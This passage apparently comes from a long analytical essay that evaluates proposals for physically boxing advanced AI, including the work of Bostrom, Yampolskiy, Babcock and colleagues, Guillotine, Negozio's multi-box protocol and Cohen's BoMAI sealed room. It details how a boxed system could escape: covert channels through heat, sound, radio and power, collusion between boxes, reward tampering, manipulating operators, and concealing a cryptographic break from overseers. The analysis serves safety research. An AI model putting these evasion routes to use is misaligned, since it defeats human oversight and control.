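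titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied that the webcam doesn't supply the right bits. An AI might well work out from two or three frames that the apple is a solid object moving through three-dimensional space, and soon afterwards that it falls with constant acceleration. But the twenty-first frame adds very little to the first twenty. To arrive at Newton's law of gravity, the AI would have to realise that masses attract each other, and nothing in the video shows this. Two apples fall side by side without moving noticeably closer together.

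Newton's law gives a gravitational pull of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. In ten seconds, each apple would move about a billionth of a metre towards the other. (The figure titotal gives is about a tenth of this, apparently because he didn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either movement.) A light breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 18th century, but he had to build special equipment, including a heavy lead ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

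The AI would also have to choose between theories that fit the video equally well. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything on the screen, so an AI that prefers simple theories would not rank it first. titotal then revealed that the two pictures he had shown readers, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer-generated, using software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

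Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would be considering it. A mind that knows enough mathematics could list general relativity among the possible theories. A long list doesn't help a boxed system much, though, because the system has to act on one theory about its surroundings, perhaps with only one chance before the operators notice, and needs some reason to choose the right one.

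Yudkowsky's story also supports pure reasoning less than its moral suggests. After the first grid, two rival theories survive ten years of work by the best minds on Earth. The second grid rules out one within 128 bits, and the third forces a major revision of the other. The people can't influence the aliens until the aliens show them how to signal back. Each time the people are stuck, new data arrives from outside, which davidad's conditions would prevent.

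*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes a related criticism, that knowledge has to be built up in sequence and that the only way to skip steps is to reuse knowledge from elsewhere.

### Theorems and measurements

In 2026, AI systems settled many mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. These results make it hard to argue that a machine needs long experience of the world to discover something new and important by reasoning.

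Mathematics, however, is a special case. A theorem follows from its axioms, so everything that determines whether a proof is correct is already inside the computer, and davidad's octopuses could prove the same theorems as the boxed system. If the system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. The system can then find its mistakes and try again millions of times without learning anything about the room.

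Whether an unfamiliar physical effect works, by contrast, depends on facts that can't be derived from axioms, such as the exact dimensions of a metal part or what is on the other side of the wall. Much engineering falls in between. If the physical laws are well known and the system has accurate plans, it can calculate what would otherwise take an experiment, and people already design bridges and chips largely this way. But plans leave out the small differences between individual parts, such as those that altered Layzell's oscillators, and a system could learn these only by measuring them.

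titotal admitted that a real AI would be far less constrained than one with two or three frames of video, and he doubted that anyone would find his conclusion very reassuring. Language models have read physics textbooks, chip manuals and a great deal of security research. They don't need to discover gravity from an apple because Newton, Cavendish and Einstein have already done the work, experiments included. This is the reused knowledge that lets a mind skip steps, and it fails davidad's first condition before the machine is even switched on.

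Such a model lacks local knowledge of its own hardware, the walls and the corridor. But it already has information about what computer rooms are usually like and only has to find out which kind it is in, so it would need far fewer observations than a system that starts with no knowledge. Prior knowledge therefore makes a small inward channel more useful. A model that had read the manual for its own cooling system might be able to interpret a few bits about temperature or timing that would be meaningless to a program that had only ever played Go.

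## What boxing proposals say about the hardware

Not all boxing proposals overlook the hardware. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) count manuals for an AI's own hardware as sensitive information to keep from it, along with books on psychology, negotiation and computer security. They doubt that hiding this information would be enough, because an AI that can run experiments might work out its surroundings "the hard way, as humanity has".

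The criticism that boxing proposals underestimate the physical resources available to the system fits the popular version of the idea better than the published proposals. In their summary, Bloom and Multicore treat physical isolation as something designers can simply decide on. The published proposals vary considerably in how much detail they give about achieving it.

### Radios that nobody installed

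In their 2012 paper on oracles, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom treated the AI's circuits as a possible tool. They assumed that designers could not stop an oracle from understanding and controlling its own internal components, and would have to make sure that it couldn't use them to break its isolation. Their example was an AI that transmits radio signals without a radio. They cited the evolved radio from Sussex as a precedent, although its circuits were receivers. The paper briefly covers premises 1, 2 and 4, three years before Yudkowsky's article on cognitive uncontainability.

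However, they thought the problem was manageable. They recommended isolating the whole installation and fitting it with devices that could automatically destroy the machine. They admitted that an oracle might escape by using undiscovered laws of physics, but judged that sensible precautions would very probably prevent a direct physical escape. They worried more about the oracle's answers. They concluded that designers should always use physical controls but not expect them to be sufficient.

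Bostrom returned to the subject in the control chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He would remove robot arms from both inside and outside the box, and put the computer in a metal mesh to stop it from transmitting radio signals. He remarked that a designer could easily have missed the need for the mesh by assuming that a machine without a purpose-built manipulator can't affect anything. Designers can plug a leak once someone has pointed it out, but he wondered how many equally subtle ones remain. This is premise 3, and one of the best-known writers on boxing made this point while describing how to build a box.

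The mesh is a better safeguard than its place on a list of precautions suggests, because it gives Bostrom the beginnings of a safety case by bound for radio at the frequencies it was built to block. He doesn't specify how much the mesh should block, and for sound, heat and the power cable the designer still has to rely on a list of precautions.

### Physics that nobody has discovered

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, tried to turn Chalmers's leakproof simulation into a practical problem in computer security. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), describes the escape routes that concern this line of work. An AI might manipulate even isolated hardware to set up a covert channel. It might persuade its guards, or exploit physical laws unknown to people (the survey mentions quantum physics and parallel universes). War, terrorism or campaigners for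 robot rights might also release it from outside.

An author who worries about parallel universes takes a broad view of physics, but the worry is of little practical use because a designer can't shield a room against a law that nobody has stated. It also draws attention away from ordinary effects of known physics that designers could measure, such as the one involving the soldering iron in Layzell's laboratory.

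Yampolskiy also adopts Lampson's rules for confinement, which are more useful here. One rule, called masking, requires that the operator be able to determine everything a confined program puts into any channel, including covert ones, and another requires a supervisor to enforce this. Yampolskiy's example of a covert channel, in the later essay *The AI containment problem*, is a processor's cooling fan. Masking would mean running the fan at a constant speed so that its noise no longer depended on the computation. The temperature of the air leaving the machine would then vary with the computation instead, because the fan would still be carrying away the processor's heat. Masking can close a channel completely, but only if the operator knows about it, and closing it may shift the effect to another channel.

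Yampolskiy's own protocol deals mainly with the screen. It sorts communication into levels by how much information passes, and restricts operators to questions he considers safe to ask. These rules limit the chosen channel, but only a list covers the hardware. He thinks secure long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

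In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues named radio emissions and hardware faults as possible problems. The 2017 guidelines mention computations that trigger "unknown corner cases in physics" and ordinary components that an AI turns into radios, but rank both below the more familiar danger of security flaws in the software used to contain the AI. Babcock and colleagues looked up the main products for isolating untrusted software in a public database of security flaws, and every one they checked had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years.

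That ranking was reasonable for the setting they had in mind, a laboratory testing a new AI on a cluster of ordinary computers. People regularly exploit software flaws, while nobody has shown an AI escaping through an overlooked physical effect. But fixing the software would not change the hardware. They also give other reasons for not relying on an air gap. Disconnecting a machine from the internet doesn't stop the AI from tampering with its tests, disabling its monitors or hiding something in the hardware that survives a restart.

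They also admit that their list is incomplete. Their examples of unintended messages include patterns in a computer's power use and information hidden in images, and they add that "presumably other modes also exist that we're not yet aware of". They propose several dissimilar layers of protection, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the whole box, and alarms that shut the system down if it breaks through an inner layer. Layers help when their weaknesses are independent, but different software barriers on one processor all share its power supply and fan, so adding another does little to stop signals sent through either.

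The guidelines divide safeguards by how much they would burden researchers. Light containment includes firewalls and standard isolation software. Medium containment may need special hardware but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is for superintelligent systems and requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that nothing could get around it, which amounts to requiring a safety case by bound.

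Babcock and colleagues give three examples of heavy containment. Limiting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them, restricts only the intended output. Putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible reduces the number of receivers, which weakens premise 5. The third is homomorphic encryption, which means computing on data that stays encrypted.

Encryption of this kind would limit the AI's control over the hardware more than the guidelines spell out. The computer carries out a fixed sequence of steps on numbers that look random to anyone without the key. The AI's reasoning would still influence the machine's physical states, but the AI could not predict how, and an outsider could not read anything from them. In the terms used earlier, the influenced states would remain, but almost all the steerable ones would disappear, including those an unknown channel would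 depend on. The argument assumes that the encryption withstands a superintelligent system, that the AI never obtains the key and that the hardware works correctly. It also does not cover the answers that someone eventually decrypts. Computing on encrypted data is so much slower than ordinary computing that running a large AI this way is impractical.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limits on how much information a system can send have another weakness when the system chooses what to reveal, because it can use even a tiny capacity to send whatever does the most harm.

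### Chips built for the purpose

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) covers the hardware in much more detail. It proposes a design for a hypervisor, the supervising layer that decides what the programs running under it may do. On an ordinary processor, the supervisor and the supervised program share parts of the chip, and each can leave traces there that reveal information to the other. Guillotine would give the AI its own processor cores and memory, with no wire connecting those cores to the supervisor's memory. The AI could use a network or an AI chip only by leaving a request in a shared area of memory for the supervisor to check.

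Within the chip, giving two programs separate parts is better than working from a list of known traces, because it blocks every trace that would pass through shared parts, including kinds nobody has thought of. Mickens and colleagues contrast their work with a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which set security levels without designing the mechanisms.

Guillotine mainly addresses inward channels, to prevent the AI from learning how the system that confines it works. The paper defines a port as any channel that delivers inputs to the AI or sends its outputs, and requires the supervisor to control every port the AI can see. The power supply and the fans are not ports in this sense, and the paper doesn't discuss emissions that leave the machine. In normal operation a Guillotine system may have a supervised connection to the outside world, so a faint emission would matter less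 than in a sealed room.

It would matter more once the operators became suspicious. Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the third, called "severed", the AI loses all its ports but its cores stay on so the supervisor can examine its memory. This is almost the same as the locked room with the screen dark and the computer still running. At the fourth, the system shuts down all the cores and physically disconnects the network and power cables. At the fifth, it damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and at the sixth, it destroys the installation, for instance by fire or flooding.

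Cutting the power does limit the system, because a stopped computation can't influence anything through known or unknown channels. Guillotine also goes offline automatically if the supervisor and the control console lose contact. Three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but it takes five to relax it. These measures protect people only if the detector or an administrator notices the trouble in time, and both would be most likely to miss an escape through an effect that nobody monitors.

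### Several boxes at once

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, assumes that boxed systems are isolated. He proposes boxing several very different superintelligent systems and letting them modify themselves until they are aligned with human values. No human would talk to them. Each system could post a proof of its own alignment to a shared record and judge the others' proofs without seeing the other systems' judgments. The largest group of systems that consistently agreed would decide which proofs were correct. A system would be released if it had a good reputation and several others had accepted its proof.

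The idea resembles questioning suspects in separate rooms. Honest systems agree because they are describing the same facts, while liars who can't confer should contradict each other. Negozio models this mathematically. If two honest systems each make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of items. He assumes that any pair containing a dishonest system agrees on only half. With n systems and m items, the chance that any pair's observed agreement differs from its expected value by γ or more is at most

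n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²)

For ten systems, 1,000 items and γ = 0.1, this is about one in five million. A threshold of 70 per cent agreement would almost certainly separate the honest group from the rest.

The result depends on the figure of one half, which Negozio justifies by pointing out that the systems differ greatly and can't communicate. Dishonest systems could use a physical channel between two boxes to settle on a common rule for answering, and a small leak at the start could be enough. They might then agree on every item. If enough systems joined them, they would form the largest group, and the protocol would treat their opinions as the truth.

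Such a leak is also easier to imagine here than in the single locked room. Premise 5 was weakest when nothing outside the box was looking for a message. In this protocol, every box might have other superintelligent systems nearby, perhaps sharing its building and electricity supply. Negozio offers large rewards for reporting hidden messages, but the reports concern messages in the shared record, and a physical signal would leave no evidence there. He also argues that if nobody detects a message, nobody has received it, but the intended recipient may have understood it and kept quiet.

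Negozio lists the design of the boxes among the paper's limitations and leaves it out of scope, including defences against electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal side channels. He also concedes that keeping many boxes raises the chance that at least one fails. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.6 per cent. The systems may also request changes to their own hardware, and the other boxed systems vote on whether a change would make escape easier. The hardware could therefore grow or change during the process without a human checking the result.

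### How far the charge holds

The table compares the proposals on the points that matter for the charge.

| Proposal | Assumption about the machine | Physical channels named | Safety case for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking inside the box* | The AI can control its own circuits | Radio, undiscovered physics | List, plus emergency destruction |
| Yampolskiy, 2011 | The AI may turn hardware into a channel | Hardware in general, undiscovered physics | List |
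| Bostrom, 2014 | Circuits can transmit without a radio | Radio | Partial bound for radio, list for the rest |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2016 | An air gap is not enough | Radio, hardware faults | List, in layers |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2017 | Some channels remain unknown | Radio, power use | List, in layers; encryption could supply a bound |
| Mickens and colleagues | Designers can build special chips | Traces in shared parts of a chip | Separation inside the chip, power cut as a last resort |
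| Negozio | Someone else has built a working box | Electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal, all out of scope | None |

Most of this literature therefore can't fairly be accused of simple oversight. Other work on AI risk also allows for surprises. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes escape both by tricking the gatekeepers and by means that "containment designers failed to anticipate". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls indefinite confinement of the most capable systems impossible, but argues that people could still make limited use of them with strong software, hardware and social safeguards.

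Much of the pessimism about boxing has little to do with hardware, though, so an author can expect boxing to fail and still underestimate the physical resources available to the system. Yampolskiy quotes a claim that researchers generally consider confinement impossible to maintain. The evidence given for that claim is Chalmers's argument about information leaving a simulation that people observe. The AI-box experiment, which many of these authors cite, concerned persuasion. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were discouraged about oracles even though they believed designers could probably prevent physical escape.

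A narrower criticism is fair, because these proposals name channels but don't work out how much could pass through them in a particular room. A designer who followed all the advice from 2012 to 2017 would have an air gap, a metal mesh and several layers of software, but no estimate of what still got out as sound or heat. Michael Cohen tried to bound everything that could leave the room in his proposal, but none of the proposals in the table includes such an attempt.

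How much this omission matters depends on how long the box has to last. Babcock and colleagues want to contain systems during testing, while developers are still trying to make them safe by other means. A week-long test would leak only about one kilobyte at the rate of 0.014 bits per second calculated earlier for a shielded emission. Negozio's protocol has no time limit. He accepts that it would run forever if the systems never aligned themselves, and the boxes would have to hold throughout.

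## Whether the laws of physics can guarantee a box

A box has less to withstand if the system inside gains nothing from what happens after the door opens. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such a system, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), and a room meant to limit everything that could leave it while the system is at work. This room comes closer to a safety case by bound than anything Bostrom, Yampolskiy or Babcock proposed.

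### An agent with nothing to gain outside

BoMAI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns to choose actions that earn it numerical rewards. An agent that tried to maximize all its future rewards would have good reason to overpower the people who give them, because it could then give itself the maximum reward forever.

BoMAI instead works in episodes of m steps. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. At step j of episode i, BoMAI picks the actions that it expects will maximise

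r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)

The sum stops at the end of the episode, so rewards in later episodes count for nothing.

The operator sits in a sealed room with the computer. If he presses the button that opens the only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the reward for every remaining step is zero. If he leaves after step 60 of a 100-step episode, BoMAI gets no reward for the last 40 steps. BoMAI could use him to gain power outside the room only after he had left, and by then all the rewards it maximizes are fixed.

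BoMAI's lack of a motive to seek outside power still depends on the walls. If it could affect something outside, and the result could come back within the same episode to raise its reward, outside power would be useful to it again. That round trip is harder to achieve than the single outward effect that might be enough for a system with long-term goals.

BoMAI must also believe that outside power is useless to it. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might come to believe its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the one the operator enters. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit its experience equally well. But an agent that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting, after he left, a process that would eventually alter that number.

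Their remedy is to penalise memory use. BoMAI considers many possible models of the world and gives each a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs to predict what happens during an episode and β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight about a thousandfold. A model that keeps track of the outside world during the episode should need extra cells, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world does not change until the door opens. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

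The proof assumes the claim about extra memory. In support, the paper compares ten simulated control tasks and finds that good agents tended to use larger neural networks when the task had more variables, though it doesn't present this as conclusive. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the case for safety in the early episodes rests on informal arguments. Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

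The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues say that all results in computer science assume this, but it is a larger assumption for a system that might influence its own hardware. If BoMAI found a physical effect in its chips that could change its stored reward during an episode, it would have a reason to exploit that effect. It could do so without leaving the room, so the main result would be a useless system, but we could no longer use the theorem to predict its behaviour.

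### Glass, vacuum and concrete

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues sketch the room, which they think a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box with nothing but his clothes. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage. The computer is set into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see its screen but can't reach its hardware. He types by blocking laser beams, and blocking one particular beam ends the episode, lets air into the gaps and unlocks the doors.

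Sensors monitor the pressure in both gaps. If it rises during an episode, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up with the operator inside, though Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's.

The argument that this room is sealed starts from three assumptions:

1. Information can cross space only as waves in matter (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
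2. The operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only his body and clothes.
3. He can't control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

They then deal with each carrier in turn. The cage blocks light, including radio, at the relevant frequencies. Any matter that broke through the glass would raise the pressure and trigger the explosives. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, and a body blocks only about one every few years. The gravitational waves from a moving person are far too weak to detect.

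Sound is the hardest to contain, because the glass box needs a solid support that can carry vibrations, unless the whole installation is in orbit. A person can produce only so much energy in an episode, which rules out very high frequencies, and very low frequencies are too slow to carry much information before the episode ends, so the designers only have to deal with a limited band. One part of the support would weaken vibrations in that band, and the next would add enough random noise to mask what was left, which by Shannon's formula limits how much information can get through.

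This is only an outline of a safety case, because Cohen and colleagues leave the design of the support as an open engineering problem and do not quantify the information that may escape. It still improves on Lampson's approach because the first assumption lists physical carriers, which are few, instead of individual leaks. A wall that stops waves in matter stops the whine of a fan, the hum of a transformer, and any sound that nobody has thought of.

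However, the appendix, which is the most careful attempt at a bound, applies this reasoning to the wrong object and hardly considers the computer. The second and third assumptions and the energy limit mention only the operator, and the appendix concludes that the room hides "information about the operator's behavior". A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts, while a single Rubin chip reportedly draws 2,300. The damped section of the support runs from the glass box to the inner concrete wall, and the computer is in that wall, beyond the damping.

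### The exchange with Cohen

In an online discussion of the design, a critic thought the engineering thorough but would not trust the room with a superintelligent system, partly because it contained potentially useful tools besides the operator and his clothes. These were the computer, its power supply, the cooling and ventilation equipment, and the equipment for input and output. All of them had to be inside the vacuum layers, because any left outside would be a way out.

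Cohen replied that they were. The power supply would be inside the inner concrete wall with the computer, and the second vacuum and the cage would be outside both. Nothing would cool the room except perhaps some ice on the floor, and an oxygen tank could supply the air. He argued that a computer can't move matter outside itself. It produces sound and light, but the outer layers would block them, and the designers could limit its noise by capping its power.

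This reply extends the bound to the computer, but the cap contributes very little by itself. To get one bit past thermal noise at room temperature, a signal must deliver at least kT ln 2 of energy to the receiver. This is the same 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules as in Landauer's limit. Suppose the designers cap the computer at 2,300 watts and, as a worst case, all of it reaches a receiver as signal. The ceiling is then

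2,300 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 8 × 10²³ bits per second

To bring this down to one bit a year, the walls would have to weaken the signal by a factor of about 2.5 × 10³¹. A real computer would be much easier to contain, because nearly all its power ends up as heat, and heat loses its rapid variations as it passes through concrete. Designers can also add noise, as in the support. But containment would depend almost entirely on the walls and the noise, and someone would have to measure both for every carrier.

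The heat also has to go somewhere, and a vacuum is a good insulator. Melting a kilogram of ice absorbs about 334,000 joules, so one such chip could melt 25 kilograms an hour, and a thousand could melt 25 tonnes. The concrete could absorb the heat of a small computer for a while. A larger one would need a coolant pipe through both gaps, and the coolant would come out warmer when the computer worked harder, unless the designers kept the computer's power use constant.

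The critic also worried about channels nobody was listening to, since an unknown effect might still move matter or feed into another channel. Cohen admitted he had dismissed this too quickly. He still thought it unlikely that physics allows other ways to send information, and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could produce them.

They then disagreed about what a proof could achieve. Cohen said that relying on a proof of physical impossibility was different from trying to outsmart an AI. The critic answered that people can prove something impossible only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent system would probably understand physics better than we do. It might discover, for example, that warping space allows faster-than-light travel, as in the hypothetical Alcubierre drive. Cohen agreed that any proof depends on a model, and restated his claim as a probability.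 He thought it very unlikely that a person or a computer, alone and with a fixed budget of energy and power, could send information by some means missing from his list, so a proof that assumed they couldn't would still be worth having.

Cohen seems right about this. The chance that the box fails is no greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the list of carriers is wrong, and a 1 in 100 chance that the builders left a flaw in a wall. The chance of failure is then at most 1.001 per cent, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. These numbers are only illustrative, but it is hard to think of sensible ones that would make undiscovered physics the larger worry.

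The critic's other argument is harder to answer. A box needs to be secure only if the AI wants to leave. If the AI can't leave, it doesn't have to be safe, though it won't be very useful. BoMAI falls between these cases because it has no motive to leave only if the walls hold for the length of an episode. But the critic was probably right that BoMAI would find it easier to manipulate the operator for a higher reward than to get through the concrete, in which case the walls would not have to be perfect.

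### How much room physics leaves for surprises

The physicist Sean Carroll has given the fullest argument that undiscovered laws are unlikely to matter in a setting like this. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (Carroll, 2010), he wrote that he had no idea how close physicists were to a theory of everything, but that they already knew the basic laws behind everyday experience. He gave the technical version in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021).

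His claim concerns what he calls the everyday-life regime, the range of energies, densities and temperatures that people normally encounter. It includes chemistry, biology and technology, but not black holes or the early universe. A computer in a concrete room is well within it. He relies on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity and agrees with every experiment so far in this regime.

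Agreement with past experiments would not be enough, because Newton's theory of gravity once agreed with them too. Nobody could tell beforehand where it would break down. It turned out to fail when gravity is strong, which shows up slightly in Mercury's orbit, but it might equally have failed for very weak gravity, for fast objects or for antimatter. Carroll argues that modern theories are different because they are effective field theories, which specify the energies at which they should work. If quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold, whatever happens at much higher energies can't noticeably change how the known particles behave at everyday energies.

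That leaves particles and forces that nobody has discovered. Carroll addresses these with crossing symmetry, a principle that relates different interactions between the same particles. If an unknown particle could push electrons strongly enough to matter in a room, physicists should have produced it by smashing electrons into their antiparticles. Any particle they have missed must therefore be too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday things.

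*Physics of Everyday Life* (2019), a blog post on Carroll's claim, objects that leading thinkers in many periods would have said the same. The ancient Greeks and physicists after Newton probably believed that they understood everyday physics. The objection resembles the historical argument for strong cognitive uncontainability, that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th. Carroll answers that no earlier theory came with a range in which it could be trusted. This seems a real difference, though he doesn't call his argument a proof, and he accepts that the principles behind it might be only approximate.

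Carroll's conclusion doesn't quite guarantee a box, because a force too weak to affect everyday life could still carry one bit to a sensitive enough detector. Neutrinos have almost no effect on anything around us, but physicists detect them with instruments that weigh thousands of tonnes. A boxed system that discovered such a force would need someone outside to have already built the right detector, and nobody builds detectors for forces they don't know about. The Alcubierre drive is even less of a worry, because warping space takes far stronger gravity than a computer could produce.

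Carroll's argument therefore makes it unlikely that a boxed system could escape by using an undiscovered force, but it doesn't rule out unexpected uses of known ones. He says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we understand the higher levels of reality, and he says that knowing about atoms doesn't help much with psychology or economics. The same is true of complicated machines. The evolved radio, Thompson's tone discriminator and the circuit that depended on a soldering iron all surprised their builders, although nobody suspects that any of them broke a known law.

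A bound on carriers deals with many of these surprises at once. But the designers calculate the bound for the wall as designed, and the real wall may differ in ways that allow unexpected uses of known physics. A seal may age, or a support may carry a vibration that they expected it to damp. Safety equipment can add to the problem. The explosives in Cohen's room respond to conditions inside it, and anyone nearby would notice if they went off, so the designers have deliberately given the room at least one way to affect the outside.

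Physics also limits how well a boxed system could plan around such flaws. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until they affect the motion of large objects. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so even an arbitrarily intelligent system can't predict such motion for long. This counts against escape plans that need a long chain of delicate effects to go exactly right, but much less against plans that use averages such as temperature, which stay predictable.

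### RAND's limits and their critics

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, writing for the US think tank RAND in 2025, made a broader case for relying on limits of this kind in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They argue that computation, information theory and physics would still limit a superintelligent system, so it would not be all but omnipotent. They suggest that engineers could build safeguards on these limits, much as they already do in computer security. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and concede that "perfect containment may never exist". Their aim is to make an attack take enough time and resources that people have a good chance of noticing it.

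In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to intercept a message between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan progresses from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment, switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a string of random bits as long as the message. For each message bit m, the sender transmits c = m + k, where k is the next bit of the pad and 1 + 1 counts as 0. Since k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is c, whatever m is. An eavesdropper who sees c learns nothing about m, even with unlimited computing power, as long as the pad is truly random, secret and never reused.

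AIvan's position is very different from a boxed system's, though. He is outside, trying to learn a secret from defenders who control their own equipment. In the locked room, the AI runs on the equipment, and the defenders are trying to contain its effects. A one-time pad protects a message from anyone who intercepts it, but it doesn't stop a computer's heat from reaching the walls of the room.

According to a published critique of the RAND report, people have already defeated many of the report's safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed an air gap. An AI could get around a Faraday cage or encryption by manipulating the people who look after them, and it might not need much bandwidth. The critique therefore rejects the report's suggestion that many existing measures against human intruders might also stop an arbitrarily intelligent AI. RAND also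 wants defenders to keep re-evaluating their security, but the critique argues that this could take years, which they might not have if AI improved quickly. The critique considers the report stronger on persuasion, where Vermeer and Heitzenrater would require several people to approve an action so that an AI would have to convince all of them.

These examples are fair warnings about how people use safeguards, but none shows anything exceeding a physical limit. An air gap removes the network connection, but a worm can still arrive on a portable drive. A Faraday cage blocks radio waves only while it is closed, and an AI that persuades a guard to open it hasn't sent a signal through the shielding. The physical limits RAND has in mind may hold even when the procedures around them fail.

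The limits from computation are less reliable. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as they get larger, and for some problems the work grows so steeply that slightly larger versions seem hopeless. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that these results mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem. Particular cases may have some regularity that makes them easy, as some cases of the halting problem do. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that such arguments leave out extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

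### Walls made of mathematics

Most encryption in practical use depends on a hardness assumption, the belief that no fast method exists for solving some mathematical problem. The main evidence for this is usually that capable people have looked for a fast method and failed. Breaking the encryption is therefore impossible in Yudkowsky's second sense, that nobody can see a way to do it. AI systems have recently been finding ways to do things that were impossible in this sense.

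In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used the company's Mythos Preview model to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected a system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice encryption hides a secret in such a grid so that someone with the key can find it easily, while anyone else faces an enormous search.

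The main result is a quantum algorithm for some problems about structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. For lattices built from a fixed number of components, each of size n, the work grows as n to a power proportional to log n. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth. For example, when n rises from 256 to 1,024, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

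The actual algorithm is much slower than this illustration at the sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, assessed how it affects ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the structured-lattice standards that the US government has adopted. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), using the algorithm to attack even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical. The speed-up also appears only as n grows, but the standards fix n at 256 and gain security by adding components. NIST (2026) remains confident in both standards.

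The hardness assumption is nevertheless less certain than it was. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the results lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers, which build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard a basic logic problem is, was also a hardness assumption. In early December, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that US agencies had warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat".

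Nothing comparable has happened to the physics that a box relies on. Experimenters have searched a range of energies, and Carroll can explain why a surprise there is unlikely. A hardness assumption covers every possible algorithm, and nobody can search those in the same way. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence for their security. But that support is also mathematical, and further research could change it.

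The difference matters for boxes that run an AI on encrypted data, the form of heavy containment that would take away most of the AI's control over the hardware. Most practical schemes for computing on encrypted data use structured lattices, typically with a single component and n in the thousands or tens of thousands. The new algorithm improves most on exponential search under these conditions, which CIRG's resource estimate doesn't cover. A boxed system without a quantum computer could not run the algorithm, but it might look for a better attack that runs on ordinary hardware. Designers could switch to unstructured lattices, but this would make the machine even slower.

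CIRG advises ordinary users to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and to design systems that can quickly replace a scheme that fails. Combining schemes would also help a box. Replacing a broken scheme is harder, because the operators have to learn that it is broken, and a boxed system that found an attack would have no reason to tell them.

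## Whether anyone would build or keep a sealed box

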